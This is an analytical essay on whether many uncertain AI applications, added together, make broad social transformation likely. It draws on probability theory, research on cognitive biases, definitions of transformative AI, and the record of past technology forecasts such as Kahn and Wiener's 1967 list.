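# Adding up uncertain AI applications to forecast broad social change

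## What the argument claims and what it needs

People propose to use artificial intelligence (AI) for many things, including reading medical scans, designing drugs, driving lorries and tutoring children. Any of these proposals may fail because the system does not work well enough or too few people use it. Some forecasts nevertheless treat a very large effect on society as nearly certain, on the grounds that there are so many proposals that they will surely not all fail.

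According to the additive argument, societal transformation is nearly certain because AI has many possible applications, even though each one is uncertain to succeed. An application is one specific use of AI. It succeeds if, by a stated date, it works well enough and people use it widely enough to have the effect its proponents claim. Societal transformation means change above a stated threshold, such as a lasting jump in economic growth or change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

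### The four steps

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. List the proposed applications of AI.
2. Give each one a probability of success by some date.
3. Combine those into a probability for the list as a whole.
4. Compare the result with a threshold for societal transformation.

Suppose the list has twenty applications, each with a 20 per cent chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all twenty fail is 0.8 to the twentieth power, or about 1 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99 per cent. The rise from 20 to 99 per cent makes the argument persuasive, and the arithmetic is correct. Any problem lies in the estimates for each application, the assumption of independence, or what a forecaster takes the 99 per cent to mean.

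The four steps are a reconstruction. Writers imply the argument more often than they state it, usually by listing many examples and leaving the reader to supply the third step. Several well-known texts contain parts of it. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 list of likely innovations corresponds to the first step, but for technology in general. McKinsey's estimate adds up monetary value across use cases rather than probabilities. Dario Amodei's essay on powerful AI derives its many benefits from one general capability.

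Holden Karnofsky comes close to this argument but does not make it. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) told readers of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy that his view depended on there being "a large number of possible paths" to AI with effects on the largest scale. Yet he put the chance of such AI within twenty years only at "at least 10%", a figure he considered moderately robust, and he was highly confident only of 1 per cent. Any one of his paths would also be enough by itself, whereas with a typical list of modest AI applications, many have to succeed and their effects have to accumulate.

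In *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, published in Second Thoughts, Steve Newman bases the case for profound change on AI becoming more adaptable than people, rather than on a list of uses. Newman expects AI to take decades rather than years to reach that threshold.

### Disjunction, conjunction and correlation

A disjunctive claim, such as "at least one of these drugs will work", is true if at least one of several things happens. A conjunctive claim, such as "all of these drugs will work", is true only if all of them happen. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states that a disjunction is therefore at least as probable as any of its parts, and a conjunction is no more probable than any of its parts.

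Adding entries to a disjunctive list, where any one is enough, can never lower the estimated probability, and adding requirements to a conjunctive list, where all must be met, can never raise it. A forecaster who multiplies ten doubtful requirements together will almost always get a low probability, and one who collects forty possible routes will tend to get a high one. The forecaster partly chooses how finely to divide the future, so both results warrant some suspicion.

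A disjunctive claim is not necessarily probable. *AI doom is not only disjunctive*, a discussion of catastrophic risk on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of ten requirements that each have a 99 per cent chance of being met. The claim that all ten are met is conjunctive, but it is still about 90 per cent likely if the requirements are independent. If ten independent alternatives each have a 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one occurs is only about 10 per cent. A commenter in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* calls the choice between the two forms a false dichotomy, because one can logically rewrite a claim in either form. For example, "at least one application succeeds" is the same claim as "it is false that every application fails". The second wording is still useful because it prompts readers to ask what could make every application fail.

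Most lists of applications are disjunctions whose members are conjunctions. A system that reads scans, for example, succeeds only if it is accurate, regulators approve it, hospitals buy it and radiologists rely on it. The probability that it is accurate is therefore too high to use as its probability of success in the second step of the argument.

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged, and correlated otherwise. If two applications each have a 50 per cent chance of success and are independent, both fail one time in four, so the chance of at least one success is 75 per cent. If both need the same advance in reliability, and so succeed or fail together, the chance is 50 per cent. If they compete for the same job and exactly one will win it, the chance is 100 per cent. In all three cases, each application has the same 50 per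 cent chance and the average number of successes is one.

A common cause is a condition that raises or lowers the chances of many applications at once. If a common cause made all twenty applications on the list succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds would fall from 99 per cent back to 20. The calculation should therefore use, for each new entry, the probability that it succeeds if all the earlier ones have failed.

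### General-purpose technologies

A general-purpose technology spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the usual example. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) adopts a definition from the economist Richard Lipsey and his co-authors, in which such a technology starts with much room for improvement and is eventually used widely and for many purposes, with many spillover effects. The paper also gives the steam engine, semiconductors and computers as examples, and reports that scholars expect AI to be the next.

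If those scholars are right, twenty applications of AI are more like twenty uses of one technology than twenty separate bets. An improvement or a persistent fault in the underlying models affects many of them at once. Anyone who bases the additive argument on AI's generality will therefore find it hard to also treat the applications as independent.

The label also doesn't indicate how large the change will be. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies despite their transformative effects. They expect AI to be normal in the same sense, with its economic and social effects arriving over decades. A technology can also cause lasting change without being general-purpose. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of nuclear weapons, which transformed warfare and international relations,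 though few people would class them as general-purpose.

### What counts as transformation

The fourth step needs a threshold, and the published ones are far apart. Karnofsky's short definition sets the bar at AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a longer definition with three tests, any one of which would do:

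- AI systems can do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or over 50 per cent of world wages.
- A technology that is itself AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

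The test about jobs and wages concerns what AI systems can do, so AI could pass it when employers had barely begun to use them. Karnofsky says that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* quotes a definition from the research group Epoch, which covers AI that would bring change comparable to the industrial revolution "if deployed widely". This definition doesn't require AI to have been adopted, but an additive argument has to include adoption because wide use is part of what success means.

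Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI requires a larger change than readers tend to assume. Luke Muehlhauser, then his colleague, found that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because it sounds like the "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to something much smaller. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charts six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. They changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. A forecaster who supports a claim about the smaller kind of revolution and then states the conclusion in Karnofsky's terms has substituted a larger claim between the third step and the fourth.

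Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone address the ambiguity by defining three levels of transformative AI. All three involve practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available to it. The levels differ in breadth (how many parts of life change) and extremity (how large the changes are). "Narrowly transformative" AI could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI could do so across most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and one sign of it would be a pervasive rise in productivity. "Radically transformative" AI would shift the basic measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. They thought that wider use of AI that already existed, for instance in surveillance or drone swarms, could plausibly reach the narrow level.

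Their paper also contains some of the best historical support for considering applications together. They find no consensus that any single technology has ever produced change on the radical scale. Clusters of technologies seem to have done so, perhaps together with other social factors, and AI is arguably a method that yields such a cluster. An additive argument therefore doesn't depend on any one application being as important as steam power. But the record covers only two revolutions, and historians know these clusters because they succeeded, so it doesn't show what share of promising clusters had little effect.

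Economists prefer a threshold they can measure. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, uses total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. As Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports it, AI is transformative if it increases productivity growth by at least three to five times the historical rate. This threshold is high. Taking a round figure of 1 per cent a year for the historical rate, the same inputs would yield about 16 per cent more output after fifteen years at that rate, about 56 per cent more at three times the rate, and slightly more than double at five times.

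Even so, growth doesn't capture every change. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* summarises work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz on how national accounts overlook free digital goods and improvements in the quality of services. A permanent change in policing or war might hardly show up in those accounts either. The editors also asked their contributors to assume that transformative AI exists, so the resulting studies are about its consequences and aren't evidence that the threshold will be crossed.

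### One panel, several answers

A survey that asked the same people about several thresholds shows how much the forecast depends on which one is used. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how a panel surveyed in April and May 2026 rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by social importance. The right-hand column adds up the experts' average probabilities from the top of the scale downwards.

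| Level by 2040 | Comparison | Probability of exactly this level | Probability of this level or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 70% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 35% |
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 11% |

The smaller the change that counts as "transformation", the more likely it is. These experts think a change on the scale of electricity is likely, and one on the scale of the invention of farming improbable, though far from negligible. In the panel's 2025 report, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, experts gave a 15 per cent chance that AI would matter no more than the video recorder, which leaves 85 per cent for something bigger. The same experts gave 32 per cent to an impact at least as great as that of the printing press or the industrial revolution. Both figures rest on the same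 evidence and differ only in the size of change they count, so quoting the 85 per cent does not show that change on the scale of the printing press is likely, however many applications a writer lists.

### What the argument has to answer

The argument needs sound probabilities. Someone has to choose the applications and give each a probability that covers everything from a working system to wide use. Each probability also has to be about the right event. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", which forecasters gave a 95 per cent chance by 2040. The question defined parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, a definition Narayanan and Kapoor consider too watered down to tell us much about AI's impacts. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked about AI that outperforms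 strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists and, if so, a 25 per cent chance that this would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly 20 per cent. The two groups of forecasters differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the definitions.

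The 99 per cent figure in the example of twenty applications depends on each one succeeding or failing independently of the others. But many uses of AI rely on the same models, chips, investors and laws, so they may fail together.

The effects of successful applications may not simply add together. Two applications may save the same hour of work, so counting both would exaggerate the total. An application may also speed up one task without finishing the whole job sooner, because the next task is a bottleneck that AI has not improved. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study by the economist Ben Jones in which physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption hold back innovation even when machine intelligence is unlimited.

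The applications also have to arrive in time. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products, adoption by individual people and firms, and spread through society, and they argue that each has its own speed limit. Muehlhauser makes a related distinction about his organisation's forecast for 2036, which required the effects to be more or less "locked in" by that year, but not complete. A forecaster who names a date therefore has to specify which of these events will happen by then. If twenty applications each succeeded in a different decade, every item on the list could be satisfied without producing the jump in growth that the argument predicts.

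## How lists of future applications are made, and how past lists fared

A forecaster who lists applications and gives each a probability relies on memory and judgement, and psychologists have tested both. Their experiments used everyday events, such as a car that won't start or a marble drawn from a bag, so they indicate the direction of errors in an AI forecast more reliably than the size. The best evidence on size comes from lists of predicted innovations whose target dates have passed, especially the list of a hundred that Kahn and Wiener published in 1967.

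### Why detailed proposals seem likely

People tend to judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave students sixty seconds to write down seven-letter words. Students asked for words ending in "ing" thought of 6.4 on average, while those asked for words with "n" in sixth place thought of 2.9. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has an "n" in sixth place, so the second task should have been easier. Other participants estimated how many such words would appear in four pages of a novel. Their median estimate was 13.4 for words ending in "ing" and 4.7 for all words with "n" in sixth place.

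An AI tutor that teaches fractions to ten-year-olds is easier to picture than "some use of AI in education", although the tutor is only one of those uses. A forecaster who works from memory will tend to list specific, much-discussed products and may overestimate how likely they are. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) warned in *Facts vs. Fears* that merely discussing an improbable hazard can make it easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Publicity for an application could have the same effect.

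Detail can also make people break a basic rule of probability. Tversky and Kahneman described a fictitious woman, Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. When participants ranked eight statements about her by probability, the great majority put "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement cannot be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy.

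Doctoral students in decision science made the same mistake on average, even though they had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics. The experiment included twelve comparisons, across participants with different training, two fictitious people and two formats. In all twelve, participants on average ranked the combined statement as more likely than its less likely part. Tversky and Kahneman also found this mistake in medical prognoses and political forecasts.

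A proposal that describes every stage an application has to pass, from a working system to wide use, makes a better story than a bare claim that the system will work, so a reader may find it more believable, even though each added stage is another point where the application could fail. This error, known as the conjunction fallacy, raises the estimated probability of each application, especially when an enthusiast has written the description.

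### Splitting one event into several

The way a forecaster divides up the future also affects the total. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In one of their studies, people put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58 per cent on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, and their averages were 22, 18 and 33 per cent, which add up to 73 per cent for the same event.

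In the theory, each description has a level of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A rather than B is the support for A divided by the support for A and B together:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Replacing a general description with a list of its parts, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, usually increases the description's support. Suppose that "AI transforms medicine" has a support of 2 for a reader and "AI does not transform medicine" has 8. The judged probability that AI transforms medicine is 2/(2 + 8), or 20 per cent. If a writer replaces the general claim with a list of diagnostic tools, new drugs and robot surgeons, its support might rise to 3 and the probability to 3/11, or 27 per cent, although the reader has learned nothing new about medicine. If the writer instead lists ways AI could fail to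 transform medicine, support for failure might rise from 8 to 12, lowering the probability to 2/14, or 14 per cent. Unpacking both sides gives 3/15, or 20 per cent again.

A list of applications spells out only the case for success, so it biases the forecast upwards. Forecasters could correct for this by listing the obstacles in equal detail. Asking about frequencies instead of probabilities might also help, because Tversky and Koehler found that the sum of people's estimates for the parts then exceeds their estimate for the whole by less. A forecaster could estimate how many of twenty applications will succeed by the forecast date, and check that number against the sum of the twenty separate probabilities.

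### What a list leaves out

A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice missing branches, using a tree for a car that fails to start. Some students saw the full tree, which had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Other students saw only three of the named branches, plus "all other problems". Everyone then imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches shown.

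Students who saw the full tree put 7.8 per cent of the delays under "all other problems". For one shortened version, the researchers removed the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Students who saw this version should have put those causes under "all other problems", raising its share to 46.8 per cent. Slovic and colleagues report that the share only doubled, and that the students assigned most of the delays from the removed branches to the three remaining ones. Professional mechanics, who averaged about fifteen years of experience, did almost as badly.

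In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start at all. If the same holds for AI, a reader given five applications will tend to think a large effect less likely than a reader given fifteen, even if both know that the list is incomplete. Missing applications would therefore bias the reader's estimate downwards, and missing obstacles would bias it upwards. Advocates of a technology have less reason to list the obstacles.

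Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches. A forecaster who lists "AI in medicine" as one application but splits "AI in law" into six could make law seem the larger field without any evidence that it is.

### Misjudging "all" and "at least one"

People also make mistakes when they combine probabilities that they know exactly. In a 1973 experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, people could bet on a simple event with a 50 per cent chance, such as drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red, with each marble put back before the next draw. Most people chose the seven draws, even though the chance of winning that bet was lower, at about 48 per cent (0.9 to the seventh power).

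Most people again preferred the simple event when the alternative was to draw a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10 per cent red. They were wrong again, because the chance of drawing at least one red marble is 1 minus 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 52 per cent. The usual explanation is that people start from the probability of a single draw and don't adjust it far enough, so they overestimate the chance that every event in a long series will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will.

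People who judge an application by intuition tend to overrate the chance that it passes every stage. They also tend to underrate the chance that at least one application on a list succeeds, as defenders of the additive argument correctly point out.

But a forecaster who calculates the chance of at least one success, as in the additive argument, avoids underestimating it through faulty intuition, while still overestimating the chance that each application succeeds. The forecast is then more likely to be too high. Suppose that each of ten independent applications has to pass four stages, with a 70 per cent chance at each. Each application has a 24 per cent chance of passing all four, but a forecaster might guess 40 per cent. The chance of at least one success is about 94 per cent with the correct figure and over 99 per cent with the guess, so the mistake hardly affects that claim. It has a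 much larger effect on the expected number of successes, raising it from 2.4 to 4.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned long-range forecaster, co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, in 1961. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener drew on five years of its work for their book *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred innovations they called "very likely" to arrive before the century ended. The list is a good test of the additive argument because they published it in advance with a deadline, and it is long enough to yield a meaningful success rate.

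Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked it after the date had passed. As Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes the method, eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds in a range of sciences independently rated every forecast on this scale:

1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that came true.
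2. "Okay": a good prediction that came true.
3. "Not Yet": it might still happen.
4. "Oops": simply wrong.
5. "What?": hard to see what the forecasters were thinking.

Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 of the hundred forecasts met that standard. The table lists the four best-rated forecasts and the four worst-rated.

| Best ratings | Worst ratings |
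|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, both worldwide and local | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and power |
| Direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers | Cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence |
| Many uses of lasers and masers, from welding to communication | Human hibernation for hours or days |

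This test was strict in one respect. A forecast that seven judges rated "Okay" and the eighth rated "Not Yet" averaged 2.125 and failed. Such splits were probably common, because the judges differed greatly in how many of the innovations they thought had occurred. They agreed most about clear forecasts, such as satellite broadcasts to homes, and least about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

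In another respect the test was lenient, because many of Kahn and Wiener's entries could come true without wide use or much effect. For example, lasers could have "multiple applications" and still change little. The share of the hundred entries that would count as successful applications may well be below 45 per cent.

### How much Kahn and Wiener expected

A score of 45 per cent is poor only if the forecasters expected much more. They wrote that, for each innovation, one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to arrive before 2000, and that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true. That would make them hugely overconfident, more so than the untrained people in studies he cites, who are right on 70 to 80 per cent of the general-knowledge questions they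 say they are 90 per cent sure about.

He had doubts about this reading because many of the forecasts are so radical and specific that he found it hard to imagine anyone expecting nearly all of them to come true. Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that 90 to 95 of the innovations each had a "great likelihood", which could be anything from about 65 to 90 per cent. They would then have expected between 59 and 86 of those innovations to succeed, so they would still have been overconfident, though less grossly.

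He changed his mind because of a second list in the book. Kahn and Wiener follow their hundred innovations with 25 "less likely but important possibilities", which they call even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between one to five and five to one, or probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. If they thought all hundred innovations on the main list were more likely than any of these, they must have given each one a probability above 83 per cent, which fits the harsher reading. This inference is slightly too strong, because two lists can differ clearly on average and still overlap. But even if they gave the main list an average probability of only 65 per cent, they expected twenty more successes than the judges found.

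Muehlhauser's other reservations are harder to answer. Nobody in 1967 polled other experts on the same hundred innovations, so there is no way to tell whether Kahn and Wiener did better or worse than their contemporaries would have. They also wrote that the book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, although Muehlhauser thinks hundreds of its statements read most naturally as predictions.

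Overconfidence on this scale would weaken a forecast of how many applications succeed more than a forecast that at least one does. If each of the twenty applications had a 10 per cent chance of success rather than 20, the probability of at least one success would fall only from 99 to about 88 per cent, but the expected number of successes would fall from four to two. Halving the chance is only an illustration, since Kahn and Wiener's record concerns innovations they called very likely, and we can't infer from it how they would have done with unlikely ones.

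### Why computing did better

Accuracy varied widely between fields. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine groups, including health, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, and the environment. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with 50 per cent or less in every other field. The concentration of correct forecasts in one field is also a sign that the forecasts in that field shared causes.

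Albright thinks the computing and communication forecasts did best because the technology was already improving steadily and getting cheaper in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend and ask what it would make possible. Falling costs also let more people experiment with the technology, and their contributions helped sustain the trend. Human hibernation had no comparable trend. The explanation is plausible, but Albright arrived at it after seeing which field had done best, and one list isn't enough to test it.

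Trends can also mislead. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil used past gains in life expectancy to predict that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year, which did not happen. Albright's advice works only for trends that continue, and in 1967 nobody could be sure that the computing trend would last another three decades.

The number of successes to expect from a list of AI applications depends heavily on which past forecasts it is compared with. AI is a computing technology, so a defender of the list can argue for something close to the 80 per cent rate, which would mean sixteen successes among twenty applications that forecasters consider very likely. But a drug that AI helped to design still has to work in patients, and hospitals still have to adopt a system that reads scans. Such applications may do no better than forecasts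 in other fields. At an illustrative rate of 40 per cent, the same twenty applications would yield eight successes.

The higher rate seems most reasonable for applications that are almost entirely software and whose performance already follows a long, steady trend. When an application requires more than software, the safer guide is the record of the field where it will be used. A careful forecaster would therefore divide the list before assigning probabilities.

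### A wider sample of forecasts

One book from 1967 is a small sample of forecasting, even with a long list. Open Philanthropy commissioned a broader check from the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covers forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, on economics, population, energy and the environment as well as technology. The researchers extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and established the outcomes of 435.

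In total, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded (35 per cent). This included 47 of the 128 technology forecasts (37 per cent). Of the 32 forecasts checked from *The Year 2000*, 12 succeeded (37.5 per cent). Success rates were similar for forecasts ten years ahead (34 per cent) and more than twenty years ahead (36 per cent).

These rates are not directly comparable with Albright's, because Mullins defined success by timing. Unless a forecast gave its own range of dates, the event had to occur within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1967 about the year 2000, that window runs from about 1990 to 2010, so an innovation that arrived in 1985 would count as a failure and one that arrived in 2005 as a success. In an additive argument with a deadline of 2000, the first would count as a success and the second as a failure.

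Success also depended on how the forecasters had worked. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten checked forecasts each.

| Method | Successes | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 | 61 | 16% |

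Trend analysis ranks first, which is consistent with Albright's explanation for the success of forecasts about computing. Expert opinion ranks last, which is a problem for lists of AI applications, most of which rest on what informed people expect. Mullins nevertheless found that every method did better than an uninformed guess.

The comparison between methods is weaker than the table suggests. All but one of the 61 forecasts from expert opinion come from a single 1964 study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer at the RAND Corporation, so the low rate may reflect that study's questions more than the use of experts. Some of its forecasts were also hard to interpret. One was that the military would have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but the bazooka, which soldiers had carried since 1942, already seems to fit that description. Mullins tried and failed to build a statistical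 model that could predict whether a forecast would succeed based on its method, subject, time frame and other features.

The review also separates a technology's existence from its wide use. Under its rules, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 counts as correct, but a forecast that they would be commonplace does not. Anyone applying these success rates to a list of AI applications should therefore check whether each entry is about existence or wide use.

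### Successes that nobody listed

A defender of the additive argument can reply that this scoring is one-sided. Albright's judges could mark a listed innovation as a failure, but they could not count important innovations that Kahn and Wiener had left out. If there were many of these, the list could have been wrong about most of its entries and still have underestimated how much technology would change. The fault-tree experiments support this reply, because they show that even professionals give too little weight to what a list omits.

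The reply is reasonable, but testing it would require making an independent list of the innovations that mattered most by 2000 and counting how many Kahn and Wiener had foreseen. Albright and Mullins instead started from the forecasts and checked whether they came true, so their results can't show how many important innovations the forecasters missed.

Without such a count, the reply lacks the number that the additive argument requires. The twenty applications, each with a true chance of 10 per cent, gave an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. If a forecaster also expects two unforeseen successes on average, and these arrive independently of one another and of the list, the chance that none arrives is about 14 per cent. The chance of at least one success, listed or unforeseen, is then about 98 per cent. The size of this increase depends on the assumed average. A sceptic who assumes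 0.2 instead of two gets about 90 per cent, and the historical reviews don't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

Some unforeseen successes would also replace listed ones instead of adding to them. Kahn and Wiener's forecast of cheap worldwide communication named satellites, lasers and light pipes only as possible means, so any technology could fulfill it, including one nobody had thought of. A list that describes applications by what they do for people already covers many unforeseen ways of doing those things, and a separate allowance for unforeseen successes would count those twice. The allowance makes more sense for a list of particular products.

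A forecaster who adds a line for "all other successes" to cover unforeseen applications should also lower the chance of each listed application to allow for unforeseen obstacles. Kahn and Wiener's record already includes the effect of such obstacles on the innovations they named. This is one reason to start from the share of similar past forecasts that came true before considering the merits of each new proposal.

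## From one success to enough successes

Suppose a forecaster has checked each proposed application against the record of similar forecasts and ended up with forty, each with a 10 per cent chance of success by the chosen date. Suppose also that they succeed or fail independently. Independence is doubtful for AI, but the assumption shows how far arithmetic alone supports the additive argument.

### Two formulas

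The earlier calculation for twenty applications works for any number n of independent applications that each succeed with probability p. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance that all forty applications fail is 0.9 to the fortieth power, or about 1.5 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 98.5 per cent.

Drug developers can use this formula to decide how many projects to run in parallel. *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* puts the success rate at about 2 per cent for each biological target that developers try to act on with a drug. At that rate, they would need 114 independent programmes for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, and 34 for an even chance. The formula suits this purpose because the developers are looking for one working drug.

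A goal that takes several successes needs a different formula. Take the chance that exactly two of the forty applications succeed. Any particular pair succeeds while the other 38 fail with probability 0.1² × 0.9³⁸, and there are 780 possible pairs, which gives about 14 per cent. The general version, the binomial formula, adds up such terms for every number of successes from k upwards:

P(at least k successes) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed over i from k to n

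Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i applications out of n. The expected number of successes is n × p, or four in this example. The chance of four or more is 58 per cent, the chance of five or more is 37 per cent, and the chance of ten or more is about 0.5 per cent. Giving the applications different probabilities with the same average hardly changes the results. If half had a 5 per cent chance and half a 15 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success would be 98.6 per cent.

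### Sliding from "some effect" to "transformation"

A writer who lists forty modest applications and concludes that AI will almost certainly transform society has usually shown only that at least one of them will almost certainly succeed. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success is 98.5 per cent, but if transformation takes ten successes, its probability is only 0.5 per cent. The error is easy to miss because "AI will have major effects" can describe either outcome.

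Ten is an arbitrary requirement, and nobody knows how many modest successes would amount to societal transformation. A defender of the argument could propose a lower number, but even getting at least five successes is less likely than not, and the probability exceeds 90 per cent only if the requirement is two or fewer. Forecasters have to state and justify whatever number they choose, not just list examples.

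A list of applications can also support a suitably modest conclusion. Schneier on Security's *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (2025) mentions translation for under-resourced languages, AI-assisted public deliberation and protein structure prediction, among other uses. It acknowledges that each is at an early stage and imperfect, and concludes only that people can use AI to advance the public interest, which a few working examples are enough to support.

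Liang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) simulated venture-capital portfolios that closely resemble the example in *Beyond Picking Winners*. One portfolio held forty AI companies and averaged 4.28 successes. When the outcomes were independent, at least one company succeeded in 98.9 per cent of the simulations, and ten or more succeeded in 0.8 per cent. The researchers assigned the success probabilities themselves, so the simulation illustrates the arithmetic but isn't evidence that real AI projects have a 10 per cent chance of success.

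### Why a longer list may not help

Lengthening the list from forty independent applications to a hundred, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, raises the chance of ten or more successes to about 55 per cent. But the sixty new applications may be less promising than the first forty, because forecasters tend to think of the best candidates first. Ten successes may also no longer be enough. If the forecaster lengthened the list by dividing the same applications into smaller ones, more of them would have to succeed to produce the same change.

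The diarist Samuel Pepys misjudged a similar problem in 1693, when he asked Isaac Newton which of three bets was most likely to win. *Isaac Newton as a Probabilist* (Stigler, 2006) describes the bets as throwing at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, and at least three with eighteen. Pepys thought the eighteen dice offered the best chance, but the probabilities are 66.5, 61.9 and 59.7 per cent respectively, so the six dice do.

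Newton calculated the first two figures correctly, but he also offered a short logical argument that Stigler shows to be mistaken. The argument did not use the probability of throwing a six, so it would also apply to weighted dice, for which the conclusion can be false. If each die shows a six a quarter of the time, throwing at least two sixes with twelve dice (84.2 per cent) is more likely than throwing at least one with six dice (82.2 per cent).

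The probability of enough successes depends on how the required share of successes compares with the probability of each one. Ten successes out of forty is 25 per cent of the list, when each entry has only a 10 per cent chance. If both the list and the requirement double, to twenty out of eighty, the probability falls from 0.5 per cent to about 0.009 per cent, because the share of successes in a longer list is less likely to be so far from its average. When the requirement is below the average, the same effect raises the probability, from 92 per cent for two or more successes out of forty to 96.5 per cent for four or more out of eighty. The additive argument is therefore strongest when transformation requires fewer successes than the list should produce on average.

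### When one application matters more than the rest

So far, every success has counted equally. Now suppose that each of the forty applications would raise gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, by 0.25 per cent if it succeeded. Suppose also that a single different application, with the same 10 per cent chance of success, would raise GDP by 10 per cent. If the gains add up without overlaps or bottlenecks, the expected gain is 1 per cent of GDP in both cases.

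The single large application has a 10 per cent chance of producing a total gain of 5 per cent or more. The forty small applications produce that much only if at least twenty of them succeed, which has a probability of about one in five billion.

The reason is that the outcomes of many small applications tend to average out. Cho, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Health of Nations Fund*, model drug projects that pay a fixed amount X with probability p and otherwise pay nothing. Without their adjustments for cost and delay, the variance of each payoff is X² × p × (1 − p), so doubling X quadruples the variance. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far outcomes typically fall from the average. It is 3 per cent of GDP for the large application, but only about 0.47 per cent for the forty small ones together. A gain of 5 per cent is therefore about one and a third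 standard deviations above the average for the large application, and more than eight for the small ones.

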